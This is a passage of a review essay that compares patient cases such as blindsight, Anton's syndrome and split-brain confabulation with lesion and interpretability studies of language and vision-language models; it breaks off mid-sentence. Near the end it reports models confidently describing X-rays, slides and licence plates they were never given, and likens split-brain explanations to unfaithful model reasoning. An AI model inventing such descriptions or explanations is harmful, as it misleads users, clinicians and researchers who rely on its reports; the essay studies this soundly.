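Michel and Lau's best evidence is an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who gave G.Y. weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so general caution is an unlikely explanation, but his bets matched his accuracy less closely on the blind side. Phillips replies that equal accuracy does not mean similar vision. A colour-blind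 driver can recognise a stop signal by the position of the lit lamp, and G.Y. may apply a stricter criterion to experiences that hardly resemble sight.

A strict criterion alone cannot explain another result, because sensitivity is supposed to be independent of the criterion. With stationary stimuli in the blind field, G.Y.'s sensitivity was lower when he answered "yes" or "no" than when he chose between two intervals, even after the usual mathematical correction. Phillips, following a suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey, answers that a criterion that drifts from trial to trial would make sensitivity look lower than it is. Michel and Lau ask why it would drift for stationary stimuli but not for the moving ones that G.Y. sometimes says he is aware of. Phillips suggests G.Y.'s greater experience with motion as a possible reason, but Michel and Lau find no evidence for it.

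Researchers can also look for signs of awareness that don't depend on what patients say. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing in cerebral blindness*, recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements in eight patients. All eight reported at least a few experiences in the blind field, but only four did so on more than a tenth of trials. The eye measures matched this division in seven patients. The eighth patient's eyes responded to the images although she rarely reported anything. She may have been aware of the images without reporting it, or she may have processed them unconsciously, and the eye measures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

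Much of this dispute is about experience, and internal perception in a model does not imply experience. Both sides agree that a forced choice can reveal information a patient has despite answering "no". If a model writes that it sees no shadow, a researcher should at least ask it which of two X-rays has the shadow before concluding that the information does not affect what it writes.

Patients can also make correct forced choices without detecting the feature they are asked about. When G.Y. had to say whether a patch was red or blue, he was right 92% of the time. His accuracy fell to chance (48%) when he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared, so he was probably responding to something about its sudden appearance rather than its colour. D.B. could tell shapes apart only when their lines differed in orientation. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (Bensemann, Bao and colleagues, 2021)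 mentions patients who could identify a triangle but not say whether it pointed up or down.

### D.F. and the slot

Brogaard (2010), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, names blindsight and the use of sight to guide movement as two apparent examples of unconscious vision. The best-known evidence for the second comes from D.F., whose carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged the lateral occipital cortex on both sides of her brain. People need this area to recognise shapes.

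Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) gave D.F. a card and placed her in front of a slot they could turn to different angles. When they asked her to hold the card at the same angle as the slot, without posting it, the angle she chose had little relation to the slot's. When they asked her to post it, she turned the card to roughly the right angle as her hand moved forward. She used her hand in both tasks, so a problem with speech can't explain the difference. Goodale and Milner concluded that one visual pathway, along the lower part of the brain, serves recognition and another, through the upper part, guides action.

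They supported this with the opposite condition, optic ataxia, which follows damage to the upper rear part of the brain. These patients can often say how a slot is tilted but misjudge the angle when they reach for it. The results form a crossover if D.F. is better than these patients at posting but worse at judging the tilt.

Pisella and colleagues (2006) doubted that comparing D.F. with optic ataxia patients was fair. Patients with optic ataxia have trouble mainly with objects away from the centre of their gaze, whereas D.F. had done well with objects she looked at directly. When Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2012) tested her with objects off to the side, her grasping was impaired too. So the crossover may be partly due to where the objects were placed.

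Schenk (2012) also questioned D.F.'s own dissociation. He used a mirror so that she reached for an object she could see but felt nothing when her fingers closed. Her grip no longer matched the object's size, so perhaps touch had been correcting her movements. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues replied that closing the fingers on empty air is a kind of pantomime. They also found that when the object she felt was always the same size, her grip still varied with the size of the object she saw, so she could not have learned from touch which grip to use. This answers the main worry about touch fairly well. D.F. remains good evidence that information can guide an action without being available for a judgement, but the pairing with optic ataxia is much less secure.

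### Anton's syndrome

Patients with Anton's syndrome have the opposite mismatch. They are completely blind but don't know it, usually because of damage to both occipital lobes, often from a stroke. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a review of people unaware of their visual deficits, describes one patient who said that a comb in front of him was a small exercise book. When his examiner asked whether the image might come from memory, he insisted that he could see the book. Another patient could not say how many fingers his doctor was holding up, but shouted that he could see well.

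The man with the exercise book gave a false description, while the other man described nothing and was wrong only about whether he could see, so a theory that explains one of them may not explain the other. One proposal is that patients mistake vivid mental images for sight. This would account for the first man's description, but not for patients who never describe anything. Vivid images alone also aren't enough to make people believe they can see, because people with Charles Bonnet syndrome lose their sight and have elaborate visual hallucinations but know they are blind. The patient must also have lost some of the ability to tell perception from imagination.

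An older theory held that the damage cuts the language areas off from the visual areas, leaving patients to talk without visual information. Michel and colleagues object that the patients can't express their blindness nonverbally either. They propose instead that to notice a loss of vision, a person has to expect a certain kind of input, compare it with what arrives, and judge that the two don't match. If any of these steps fails, the person detects no error and assumes nothing is wrong. In several cases patients realised they were blind only as some of their sight came back, which makes sense if they need some input to compare with their expectations. But some patients also have memory problems or frontal lobe damage, and it is hard to know how much these contribute to their unawareness.

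When models describe X-rays they were never given, the result looks a lot like the exercise book case. The three-step account suggests testing whether anything in the model's internal states indicates that the expected image is missing, regardless of how good the description is.

### C.K. and the use of stored knowledge

A detailed visual description could come from what a patient knows rather than what they see. Michel and colleagues mention a man who had lost all colour vision without realising it. When someone asked whether it was hard to eat colourless food, he replied that you just know what colour food is, and that spinach "is just green".

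C.K. still knew objects and their names after a car accident left him unable to recognise many of them by sight. *Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception* (Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur, 1994) reports that he could see parts of objects but could not put them together. Brain scans found no local damage, only a hint of thinning in both occipital lobes. He named 18 of 60 line drawings, where comparable healthy people name about 57, and called a dart a feather duster. In a separate test, he recognised all 23 real objects by touch but only 16 by sight.

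Behrmann and colleagues then asked him which of two objects was larger, for instance a banana or a spider. He got all 30 pairs right when he heard the names and had to rely on memory, but only 19 when he saw drawings of the same pairs at the correct relative size, which is not reliably better than guessing. He also drew 30 of the objects he had failed to recognise, and 29 of the drawings were easy to identify. When the researchers later showed him his own drawings, he couldn't identify any of them.

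C.K. was probably using mental images rather than facts he had learned in words. The drawings support this, and so does a test in which he followed spoken instructions to build letters in his head from the parts of other letters and then named the result. He got 22 of 24 right, about the same as healthy people.

Two other patients, R.M. and D.W., had the opposite problem to C.K. and could recognise objects but not call up images of them. Together, the three patients form a double dissociation between imagery and perception. Behrmann and colleagues still propose that the two share one system, because other evidence, from brain scans and experiments on healthy people, suggests that they overlap. In their account, recognising a picture requires grouping its lines into an object, which C.K. could no longer do. A remembered object comes with its parts already in place, so imagery can skip that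 step. This is a real case of what Glymour described, a double dissociation without separate systems.

C.K.'s case shows that a rich and accurate visual description is very weak evidence that the speaker recognises what is in front of them. He could draw an electric guitar in detail from memory, but he could not use that memory to tell whether the picture on the table was a guitar. Similarly, only details specific to one patient's X-ray would show that a model's description of it came from the image. The case doesn't show that patients with Anton's syndrome also answer from memory, because C.K. did so at the researchers' request.

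### The chicken claw and the snow scene

In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to control epilepsy. Each half receives the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. In *The Integrated Mind*, Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978) describe showing a patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left at the same time. They asked him to pick related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

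The snow scene had reached only the right half of his brain, so the left half, which produced the explanation, had no information about why he chose the shovel. Gazzaniga later called the process that fills such gaps the "interpreter". This is the closest case here to unfaithful reasoning in a model, because P.S. was explaining a choice rather than describing something he saw. His explanation was coherent and fitted the facts available to his left hemisphere, but the experimenters knew it was wrong because they had supplied the real cause themselves.

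This reading assumes that information on the left could not reach P.S.'s speech. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split Brain*, found a less complete division in two patients, who could report objects anywhere in the visual field, by voice or with either hand, but could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person. Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues (2018) replied that one half of the brain can cue the other through body movements, and that each half has some control over the hand on its own side. These mechanisms could produce unified behaviour without unified consciousness.

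Whoever is right about consciousness, the surgery alone doesn't guarantee that a patient's speech has no access to information from the left visual field. Experimenters have to check this in each patient, using the same kind of picture and response as in the experiment itself. P.S.'s story about the chicken shed is still a false explanation, but it doesn't show how often people without split brains explain themselves this way.

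### Do blindsight and Anton's syndrome form a double dissociation?

Blindsight seems to spare perception but impair report, and Anton's syndrome seems to do the reverse. If that were right, perceiving and reporting would be separable in both directions.

However, the two patients did different tasks. G.Y. judged the direction of a moving spot and said whether he had experienced it, while the man with Anton's syndrome described an object his examiner held up. For the crossover test, both patients would have to do both tasks, and the result would depend on what counts as a good report.

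Whether G.Y. and the patient with Anton's syndrome show a crossover depends on how their reports are scored. If the score is how often a patient claims to see something, the patient with Anton's syndrome would score higher on reports and G.Y. would score higher on forced choices, which is a crossover. But anyone who always says "yes" gets a perfect score on that measure. If the score is instead how well "yes" and "no" distinguish trials with a stimulus from trials without one, the patient with Anton's syndrome would score zero, because he claims to see in both cases. G.Y. would do at least as well on reports and better on forced choices, so there would be no crossover, and more severe damage to a single visual system could explain the whole pattern, as in a resource artefact.

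*Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, 2023) describes a stroke patient, S.T., who is a better comparison for G.Y. His task was very similar to G.Y.'s. A checkerboard drifted up or down in his blind field, and he had to choose the direction and then rate his certainty from 1 to 3. He was often right with coarse patterns. With fine patterns that moved fast and had high contrast, he performed at chance, but his average certainty was 2.65. This is the opposite of G.Y.'s result with a slow spot, when he was accurate but reported nothing.

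Even this crossover needs only one visual signal, provided that the two patients have different criteria. S.T. also gave moderate or high certainty on about half of the trials in which there was no checkerboard at all. In the model above, someone with *d*′ = 0 and *k* = 0 says "yes" half the time, whether or not there is a stimulus, and picks the right interval half the time:

| | *d*′ | *k* | Says "yes" to a stimulus | Picks the right interval |
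|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious patient | 2 | 3 | 16% | 92% |
| Liberal patient | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The cautious patient is better at choosing and the liberal one says "yes" more often. They differ in the strength of the signal and in their willingness to report it, but neither has a separate system for seeing and for saying. (S.T.'s ratings were of certainty about direction, not of experience as such, so the comparison with G.Y. is loose in any case.)

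Reports need to be scored in a way that bias cannot affect. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes a study by Garric and colleagues that did this. They asked 17 patients with damage to one occipital lobe to rate their experience on a five-point scale that included "I felt something", then measured how well the ratings separated trials with a target from trials without one. Four patients' ratings did this better than chance, although these patients could not identify the target. Noticing that something is there is easier than saying what it is, so that result alone isn't surprising. But three of the four were also at chance in a detection task, which, like the ratings, concerned whether a target was there.

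These three patients are the most interesting counterpart to G.Y., whose forced choices about stationary stimuli were more sensitive than his "yes" or "no" answers. A chance score can mean only that a test was too short to detect a weak ability, so the result needs repeating. To establish a crossover, researchers would have to give G.Y. and one of these patients the same stimuli and both kinds of test. Even then the conclusion would be limited, because an artificial network simulating patients who recognise faces without knowing it produced a similar split without a separate part for awareness.

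The human cases are good evidence that reports can miss information that affects behaviour, and that people can confidently report perceptions they don't have. They don't yet show a clean double dissociation between perception and report. A study of a model could avoid the main problems by testing both with the same images and the same feature, and by scoring the model's written reports on blank images as well as real ones.

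### Language can change what the visual areas do

All these comparisons assume that people first perceive something and then describe it in language. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language also influences activity in the visual areas. They scanned 33 stroke patients with damage to the connections between visual and language areas but not to the part of the visual cortex under study. The patients looked at grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red.

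For every pair of pictures, the researchers compared the difference in brain activity patterns with the difference inside two vision models, CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and MoCo, which was trained on images alone. In patients with more damage to the tract between the left visual cortex and a language region called the left angular gyrus, brain activity resembled CLIP less and MoCo more. After controlling for the total size of the damage, the health of the tract correlated with resemblance to CLIP at 0.41 and with resemblance to MoCo at −0.50. The matching tract on the right showed no such relation, which suggests that the effect has to do with language and not with combining information in general.

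Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence, but strokes are not randomly assigned, and 33 patients is a small group for a correlation. They tested the connections to several language regions and found the effect for only one. Deciding whether a grey strawberry is normally red also requires knowledge about strawberries, so the visual areas may have been active partly because the patients were retrieving that knowledge. Even if the link is causal, language might influence vision moment by moment, or the visual cortex might have reorganised in the months after the stroke.

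If Chen and colleagues are right, damage to the link between vision and language changes perception as well as removing the report, so a patient's visual areas after the injury are not a reliable guide to what they did before. The same problem arises in a vision-language model only if the question comes before the image, because words that come after the image cannot change the states at the visual tokens.

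## What damaged artificial networks show about dissociation

Nobody knows in advance how a patient's brain is organised, but researchers who build an artificial network know its design. They can therefore test the neuropsychologists' method of inference by damaging the network, inferring its organisation from its deficits as if it were a patient, and comparing the conclusion with the design.

### Covert recognition in a damaged face network

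People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces after a brain injury, though they often know the same people by voice or name. In the 1980s researchers found that some of these patients still react to faces they fail to recognise. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* describes two of the signs. The patients' skin conductance differs between familiar and unfamiliar faces, and they learn a face's true name faster than a false one. The usual explanation was that their face recognition system still worked but had lost its connection to whatever makes recognition conscious.

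In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) proposed that the face system itself is damaged, and that what remains of it is enough for the indirect tests but not for recognising anyone. They built a network to see whether this could work. One group of units represents how a face looks, another represents facts about a person, such as their occupation, and a third represents names. Hidden units connect the groups in both directions, so when the network receives a face, activity passes back and forth until it settles into a stable pattern. Training adjusts the connections until each face brings up the right facts and name.

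The researchers then removed some of the units on the visual side, and the network failed to name most faces. It still showed covert recognition in three tests modelled on those for patients. The first compared how fast it relearned true and false pairings of faces and names. The second compared how fast it settled on familiar and unfamiliar faces. In the third, it judged the occupation that went with a name while a face was also present, and it was faster when the face belonged to someone with the same occupation.

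Relearning shows why most clearly. Suppose that a name is a pattern of ten units, each on or off, and that the damaged network gets seven of them right when shown a face. The resulting pattern may be closer to somebody else's name, in which case the network names the wrong person. To relearn the true name, the network has to correct only three units. A name chosen at random would match its output on only about five units, leaving about five to correct. The network therefore learns the true name faster, even though it could not produce it. The occupation test works similarly, because a partly correct pattern favors the right occupation.

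This network has no part for awareness and no separate route for covert recognition. If a vision-language model's internal states contain information about a shadow that its written reasoning leaves out, the reason may be the same. The visual information may be too weak to change the words but strong enough for a more sensitive test to detect. If so, the model should start to mention the shadow as it becomes more obvious. If the model keeps leaving out a shadow that its internal states represent strongly, weak perception can't be the reason.

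*Understanding covert recognition* (Burton, Young and colleagues, 1991) describes a rival network with the damage in a different place. The units that recognise faces are intact, and weakening their connections to units that each represent one person is enough to reproduce the covert recognition of a patient known as PH. Overt recognition requires a person's unit to pass a threshold, but activity below the threshold can still affect other judgements. Since both networks produce much the same behaviour, we can't tell from behaviour alone which is closer to the brain.

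Brain recordings haven't settled the matter either. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Viewpoint*, discuss a patient, FE, who could not say whether two photographs showed the same person if the expressions differed, but whose brain responses distinguished matching from mismatched faces as early as those of healthy people. The researchers who tested him inferred that his early face perception was normal, which would count against Farah and colleagues' explanation. But one part of his brain response was unusually large, and Stone and Valentine think his early perception may have been abnormal. In a vision-language model, a researcher could measure the visual states directly.

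Stone and Valentine also found a mistake in the patient findings that both networks were supposed to explain. Researchers had generally reported that patients could not tell which of two faces was familiar, even when forced to guess. But nine of ten patients with severe prosopagnosia scored above 50%, and the average was 55.5%, or 53.3% without one patient who scored 75%. The individual tests were often too short to reveal such a small effect; one patient, FE, had only 16 trials. Neither network clearly reproduces this effect. Farah and colleagues had suggested that faster settling could signal a familiar face, but in their damaged network the difference in settling speed disappeared while other signs of covert recognition remained.

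The wording of the question also mattered. Greve and Bauer showed a patient some new faces and later paired each with one he had not seen. He picked the face he had seen 53% of the time when asked which one he had studied, but about 70% of the time when asked which one he preferred. By analogy, a model that fails when asked which X-ray has a shadow might do better when asked which patient a doctor should see first.

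*Simulating face recognition*, a critique of Farah and colleagues' network, objects that the network can simulate only the data for which it was created. This is a serious weakness in a theory of how people recognise faces, but it matters less for the inference from dissociation, where one working example is enough to show that naming can fail and covert recognition survive even when neither has a separate system. Burton and Young, in *Simulation and explanation*, were still disputing with O'Reilly and Farah in 1999 whether this is what happens in patients.

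Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, questioned the assumption that undamaged parts go on working as before, which she called the locality assumption. In a network whose parts constantly influence each other, damage to the visual units also changes the activity of intact units elsewhere. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked in reply how her models violate the assumption. The answer depends on what "working as before" means, because the intact units still combine their inputs by the same rule, but their activity changes because the inputs do. A researcher who disables a model's visual components and then examines its reasoning is therefore seeing how the reasoning components respond to abnormal input.

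### Plaut's two kinds of word

Farah and colleagues produced a single dissociation, a pattern that differences in sensitivity between tests can explain. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, got opposite deficits from one network. His work concerned two patients with reading disorders. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, and the obvious conclusion from such a crossover is that the brain has separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

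Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes Plaut's network as having 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten hidden units between them. Ten further "clean-up" units exchange activity with the meaning units and push an incomplete meaning towards the nearest complete one. The network learned to read 40 words. The only difference Plaut built in between concrete and abstract words was that concrete words had more features of meaning.

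Cutting connections from the letter units to the first hidden layer made the network lose more abstract words than concrete ones. Cutting connections to the clean-up units had the opposite effect. A concrete word has many features that support each other, so the clean-up units can restore its meaning from damaged input. An abstract word has few such features, so it gets less help from the clean-up units and depends more on accurate input. Every word uses both parts of the network, but to different degrees.

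This refutes the inference from a crossover to a separate system for each kind of word. It doesn't refute Glymour's more modest conclusion that one part contributes more to one ability and another part more to the other, because that is true of Plaut's network. Bullinaria argues that the dispute is mostly over whether to call the two parts "modules", and suggests dropping the word. Dropping it would help with vision-language models too. If ablating one set of components mainly impairs a model's descriptions and ablating another mainly impairs its inferences, researchers can say that descriptions depend more on the first set without deciding whether either set is a module.

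The network's deficits also varied when Plaut repeated the damage at random. On average, damage to each pathway produced the pattern described, but individual lesions to either pathway could produce either deficit. A neuropsychologist who saw one patient with each deficit could not tell which pathway was damaged in which patient.

Interference can produce dissociations, as damage can. Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, analysed an experiment in which healthy people remembered either verbal or spatial sequences while doing a second task. A verbal second task interfered with verbal memory but not spatial memory, while a spatial second task interfered mainly with spatial memory. Poirier and colleagues fitted these results with a single model of memory in which every item is a list of features, and a new item erases any feature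 it shares with the one before. Verbal items share more features with each other than with spatial items, so they erase more of each other. If researchers tested a vision-language model by adding distracting pictures to one task and distracting text to another, shared features alone could produce a double dissociation.

### Finding double dissociations by chance

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) damaged a network with only a single route and a single mechanism, and still found lesions with opposite effects. They argue that the effects of damage follow a bell curve and that apparent double dissociations come from its two ends.

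Suppose a thousand random lesions impair two tasks equally on average, but the gap between the tasks varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will then leave performance on the first task more than 20 points better than on the second, and about 23 will do the reverse. Someone could publish one case from each group and report a striking double dissociation. Neuropsychologists are especially prone to this selection error because they write about patients with large and unusual gaps.

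Retesting the same two lesions on new items only partly solves the problem. It rules out luck in the choice of items, but the damaged connections may still matter more for one task in that particular network because of how training happened to distribute the work. A better check is to retrain the network from a different random start and damage the same place. The effect should return if the network's design gives that place a particular role, but an effect that was an accident of training will probably appear somewhere else. Retraining a large vision-language model is very expensive, so related models with the same architecture are the practical substitute.

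Bullinaria's reply is that many of these accidents happen only in small networks. Each output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units, and he measures how large each contribution is relative to the total:

*C* = one unit's contribution / sum of all contributions

If an output's total of 2 comes from contributions of 6, −5 and 1, removing the unit that contributes 6 (*C* = 3) changes the total to −4 and reverses the output. If the same total came from a hundred contributions of 0.02, removing any one of them would make almost no difference. In his simulations, networks with 30 hidden units had many contributions larger than the total, and networks with 100 had very few. As the networks grew, the double dissociations turned into single ones, with damage always affecting the harder items first. He estimates that avoiding accidental double dissociations takes tens or even hundreds of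 times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

Today's language models are much larger, but size protects a network only if no unit contributes far more than the rest. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that disabling a handful of critical neurons can make a large model output only repetitive noise. Researchers therefore need to measure how concentrated the contributions are in the model they are studying.

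Bullinaria also found an exception to his own rule. He trained one network on regular items, which all followed the same pattern, and irregular ones, which it had to learn separately. Regular items and common items survived damage better. When the irregular items were common enough, these advantages worked against each other, and damage across the whole network could produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Which items failed faster depended partly on whether he removed units or connections. So two research groups that used different kinds of ablation could find opposite gaps in the same model and mistake the effect of their methods for evidence of two systems. Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on the earlier simulations, concludes that each case has to be judged on its merits and in light of other evidence.

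### A processor with three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the method to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the type of chip used in early Atari video games, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

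Disabling some transistors stopped one game and left the other two running. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the results form a clean double dissociation. There is no sampling error, and repeating the lesion gives the same result every time, so the objection that such cases are unstable doesn't apply. Yet no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits, for example for adding numbers, and a game may fail because it needs an operation that the other two don't use when they start.

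The experiment shows that a part can be necessary for a behaviour without having that behaviour as its function. The transistor is necessary for the game, which fails without it, but running that game is not the transistor's function. A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, because a single broken transistor may crash it, while brains and large language models usually tolerate small injuries. Selective failures from tiny lesions are therefore less likely in a language model, but when one occurs, it still doesn't establish what the damaged part is for.

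The choice of behaviours caused much of the trouble. The three games were programs that used the same hardware. If the researchers had compared single operations, such as adding and storing a number, they would have learned more about the circuits from their lesions. "Describing an X-ray" and "reasoning about an X-ray" may be more like games than like operations. Both require a model to recall medical terms, keep track of left and right, and write grammatical sentences. A component that only one of the two tasks happens to need could be mistaken for a perception or reasoning component.

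### Aphasia in language models

Several groups have recently damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. In the broadest of these studies, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models of about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed some or all of the weights in one component of one layer. The component belonged to either the attention heads or the feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position separately. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the damaged models' answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

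Feed-forward and attention lesions did about the same amount of harm, causing at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of answers respectively. They differed more in which symptoms they caused. Feed-forward lesions led to more answers that were unclear, formulaic or off topic, whereas problems with fluency and garbled word forms made up a larger share of the symptoms after attention lesions. This difference appeared in all three model families and when the researchers used a different scorer.

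That makes the difference reliable, but it is small. "Meaning unclear", the symptom with the largest difference, was only 2.2 percentage points more common after feed-forward lesions. Roll and colleagues combine the differences on all symptoms into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 3.73 points. Six symptoms that were more common after feed-forward lesions account for nearly all of it, so it is unlikely that any symptom was clearly more common after attention lesions, which a crossover would also require. When the lesions removed a component completely, the distance rose to 8.05 points. That is better evidence that the components have different roles, although "attention" and "feed-forward" are still very broad locations.

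Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 human texts on the same symptoms, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than to others, but the mixture and total number of symptoms differed greatly from the patients'. The researchers conclude that human aphasia reflects how the human brain is organised, and isn't simply what happens when any language system breaks. So we can't use a name such as "Broca's aphasia", which usually means halting and ungrammatical speech, to identify which part of a model has failed.

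Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, disabling a component in one layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between the two kinds of component reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. So if disabling a component in a single layer has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component plays no role.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They trained copies of a model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often meaningless. They then identified the units that contributed most to that training and disabled them in the original model. This caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than disabling the same number of random units, so the amount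 of damage can't explain the difference. But the chosen units may simply have been more important for language in general. To show that each set is specific to one type of aphasia, disabling the two sets would have to produce opposite deficits, which the study's main outcome, a single score for the severity of aphasia, can't reveal.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searches directly for sets of attention heads that make a language model sound aphasic when disabled. It uses a classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search first disables each head on its own and ranks the heads by how aphasic the classifier rates the resulting answer. It then disables heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier assigns the target type of aphasia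 a probability above 0.5. Finally, it restores every head it can while keeping the probability above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, while the best method guided only by statistics of patients' speech succeeded in 10. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. But the effects of the lesions did not generalise well beyond the kind of text the classifier was trained on.

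If the disabled heads were responsible for grammar, removing them should damage grammar whatever the topic. A lesion that made a model ungrammatical about Cinderella but not about other subjects would identify only heads that the Cinderella answer needed, much like a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong. The method may partly explain this limit. Each search tests a single answer and restores as many heads as possible, so the final lesion is barely large enough to meet the criterion. Even a small change of task could then undo the result. A search for a model's "reasoning heads" would have the same weakness if it used one set of X-rays and stopped as soon as the reasoning failed.

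The lesions for different types of aphasia also shared many heads. Another intervention was to add a direction to the model's internal states, computed from the difference between patients' and healthy people's transcripts. Its effects carried over to other tasks better than those of the lesions. This suggests that the model represents the difference between aphasic and healthy speech quite generally, even if no small set of heads is responsible for it.

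Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to check a model's lesions against those of stroke patients in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained a statistical model to predict where a patient's brain is damaged from the kinds of errors the patient makes. They then disturbed the layers of LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, had it name pictures, and fed its errors to the statistical model. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted brain damage resembled that of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's more closely than expected by chance.

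The comparison uses only the model's proportions of errors, so it does not link places in the model to places in the brain. A random process that produced the same proportions would get the same score. The result shows that the damaged model's errors often fall within the human range, and that errors predict brain damage in humans. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that a match does not imply the same mechanism.

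### A part the model never had

All these studies have to work out what a lesion removed. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, avoid this by studying something a model lacks by design. When people name a picture, they select a word and then assemble its sounds. Psychologists have long debated whether these are separate stages. Their model, LLaVA, selects words but never assembles sounds, because it produces pieces of written text. If the stages are separate, the model's errors should resemble patients' word-selection errors, such as "dog" for "cat", but not their sound errors, such as "mat" for "cat".

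Yang and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights, had it name 175 pictures about 37 million times in all, and compared its responses with those of 88 patients who had named the same pictures. They tested whether the same pictures caused each kind of error in the model and the patients, rather than whether both made each kind equally often. A match across pictures is less likely to arise by accident. For six of eight response types, including correct answers, the correlations across pictures were between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlation was 0.11 for real words that sound like the target and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target, and neither differed reliably from zero.

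The prediction came from the model's design and could have failed, which is a strength. But the boundary is less clear than it first appears. Invented words that sound similar to the target are also errors of sound, and they were among the six types that matched, though Yang and colleagues had left open whether they would. The weakest of the six correlations is also only about two standard errors above 0.11, if we treat the two values as independent.

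The patients attempted each picture about 945 times, so noise in their scores could hide a true correlation mainly for very rare errors. A bigger concern is that some pictures are hard for everyone because they are unclear or show unusual objects. The patients and the model could then fail on the same pictures even if they select words differently. Removing the effects of word frequency and picture clarity before computing the correlations would help to distinguish shared difficulty from similar word selection.

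A known absence has an advantage over an ablation because no part of the missing ability remains to support covert performance, as it did in Farah and colleagues' network. For X-rays, the equivalent is a language model with no vision encoder, which can't perceive the image. Researchers could give it the same question and patient history as a vision-language model and compare what the two write about each patient. If both models describe the same findings in the same patients, the image probably contributed little. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the models may also have learned different things about medicine from their training text.

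## Removing or replacing the image

Researchers can blind a vision-language model for a single question by leaving the image out, whereas a language model without a vision encoder can never see an X-ray. Leaving the image out is the cleanest lesion available because it stops all visual input without changing the weights, and researchers can put the image back and ask the same question again.

### Two hundred questions without images

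Asadi and colleagues assembled 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates. They sent each question as written, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image and no warning that one was missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

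All the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Many were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

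A judge that reads only the response could easily be wrong. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared human labels with those of a smaller model given the same judging instructions. The labels agreed well when the image was blank, but much less when the tested model received a real image that didn't match the question, partly because the judge counted accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages. The rates for missing images are therefore probably about right.

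### How much accuracy survives

An invented description can still lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, shows how this works. GPT-5.1 got 456 of them right without images, which is 43.8%, and 61.5% right with images. The ratio is 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71. But some of those answers were lucky. Ahmed and colleagues' figures imply that random guessing gets about 22% of MicroVQA questions right, and a fairer ratio compares only what the model achieved beyond that:

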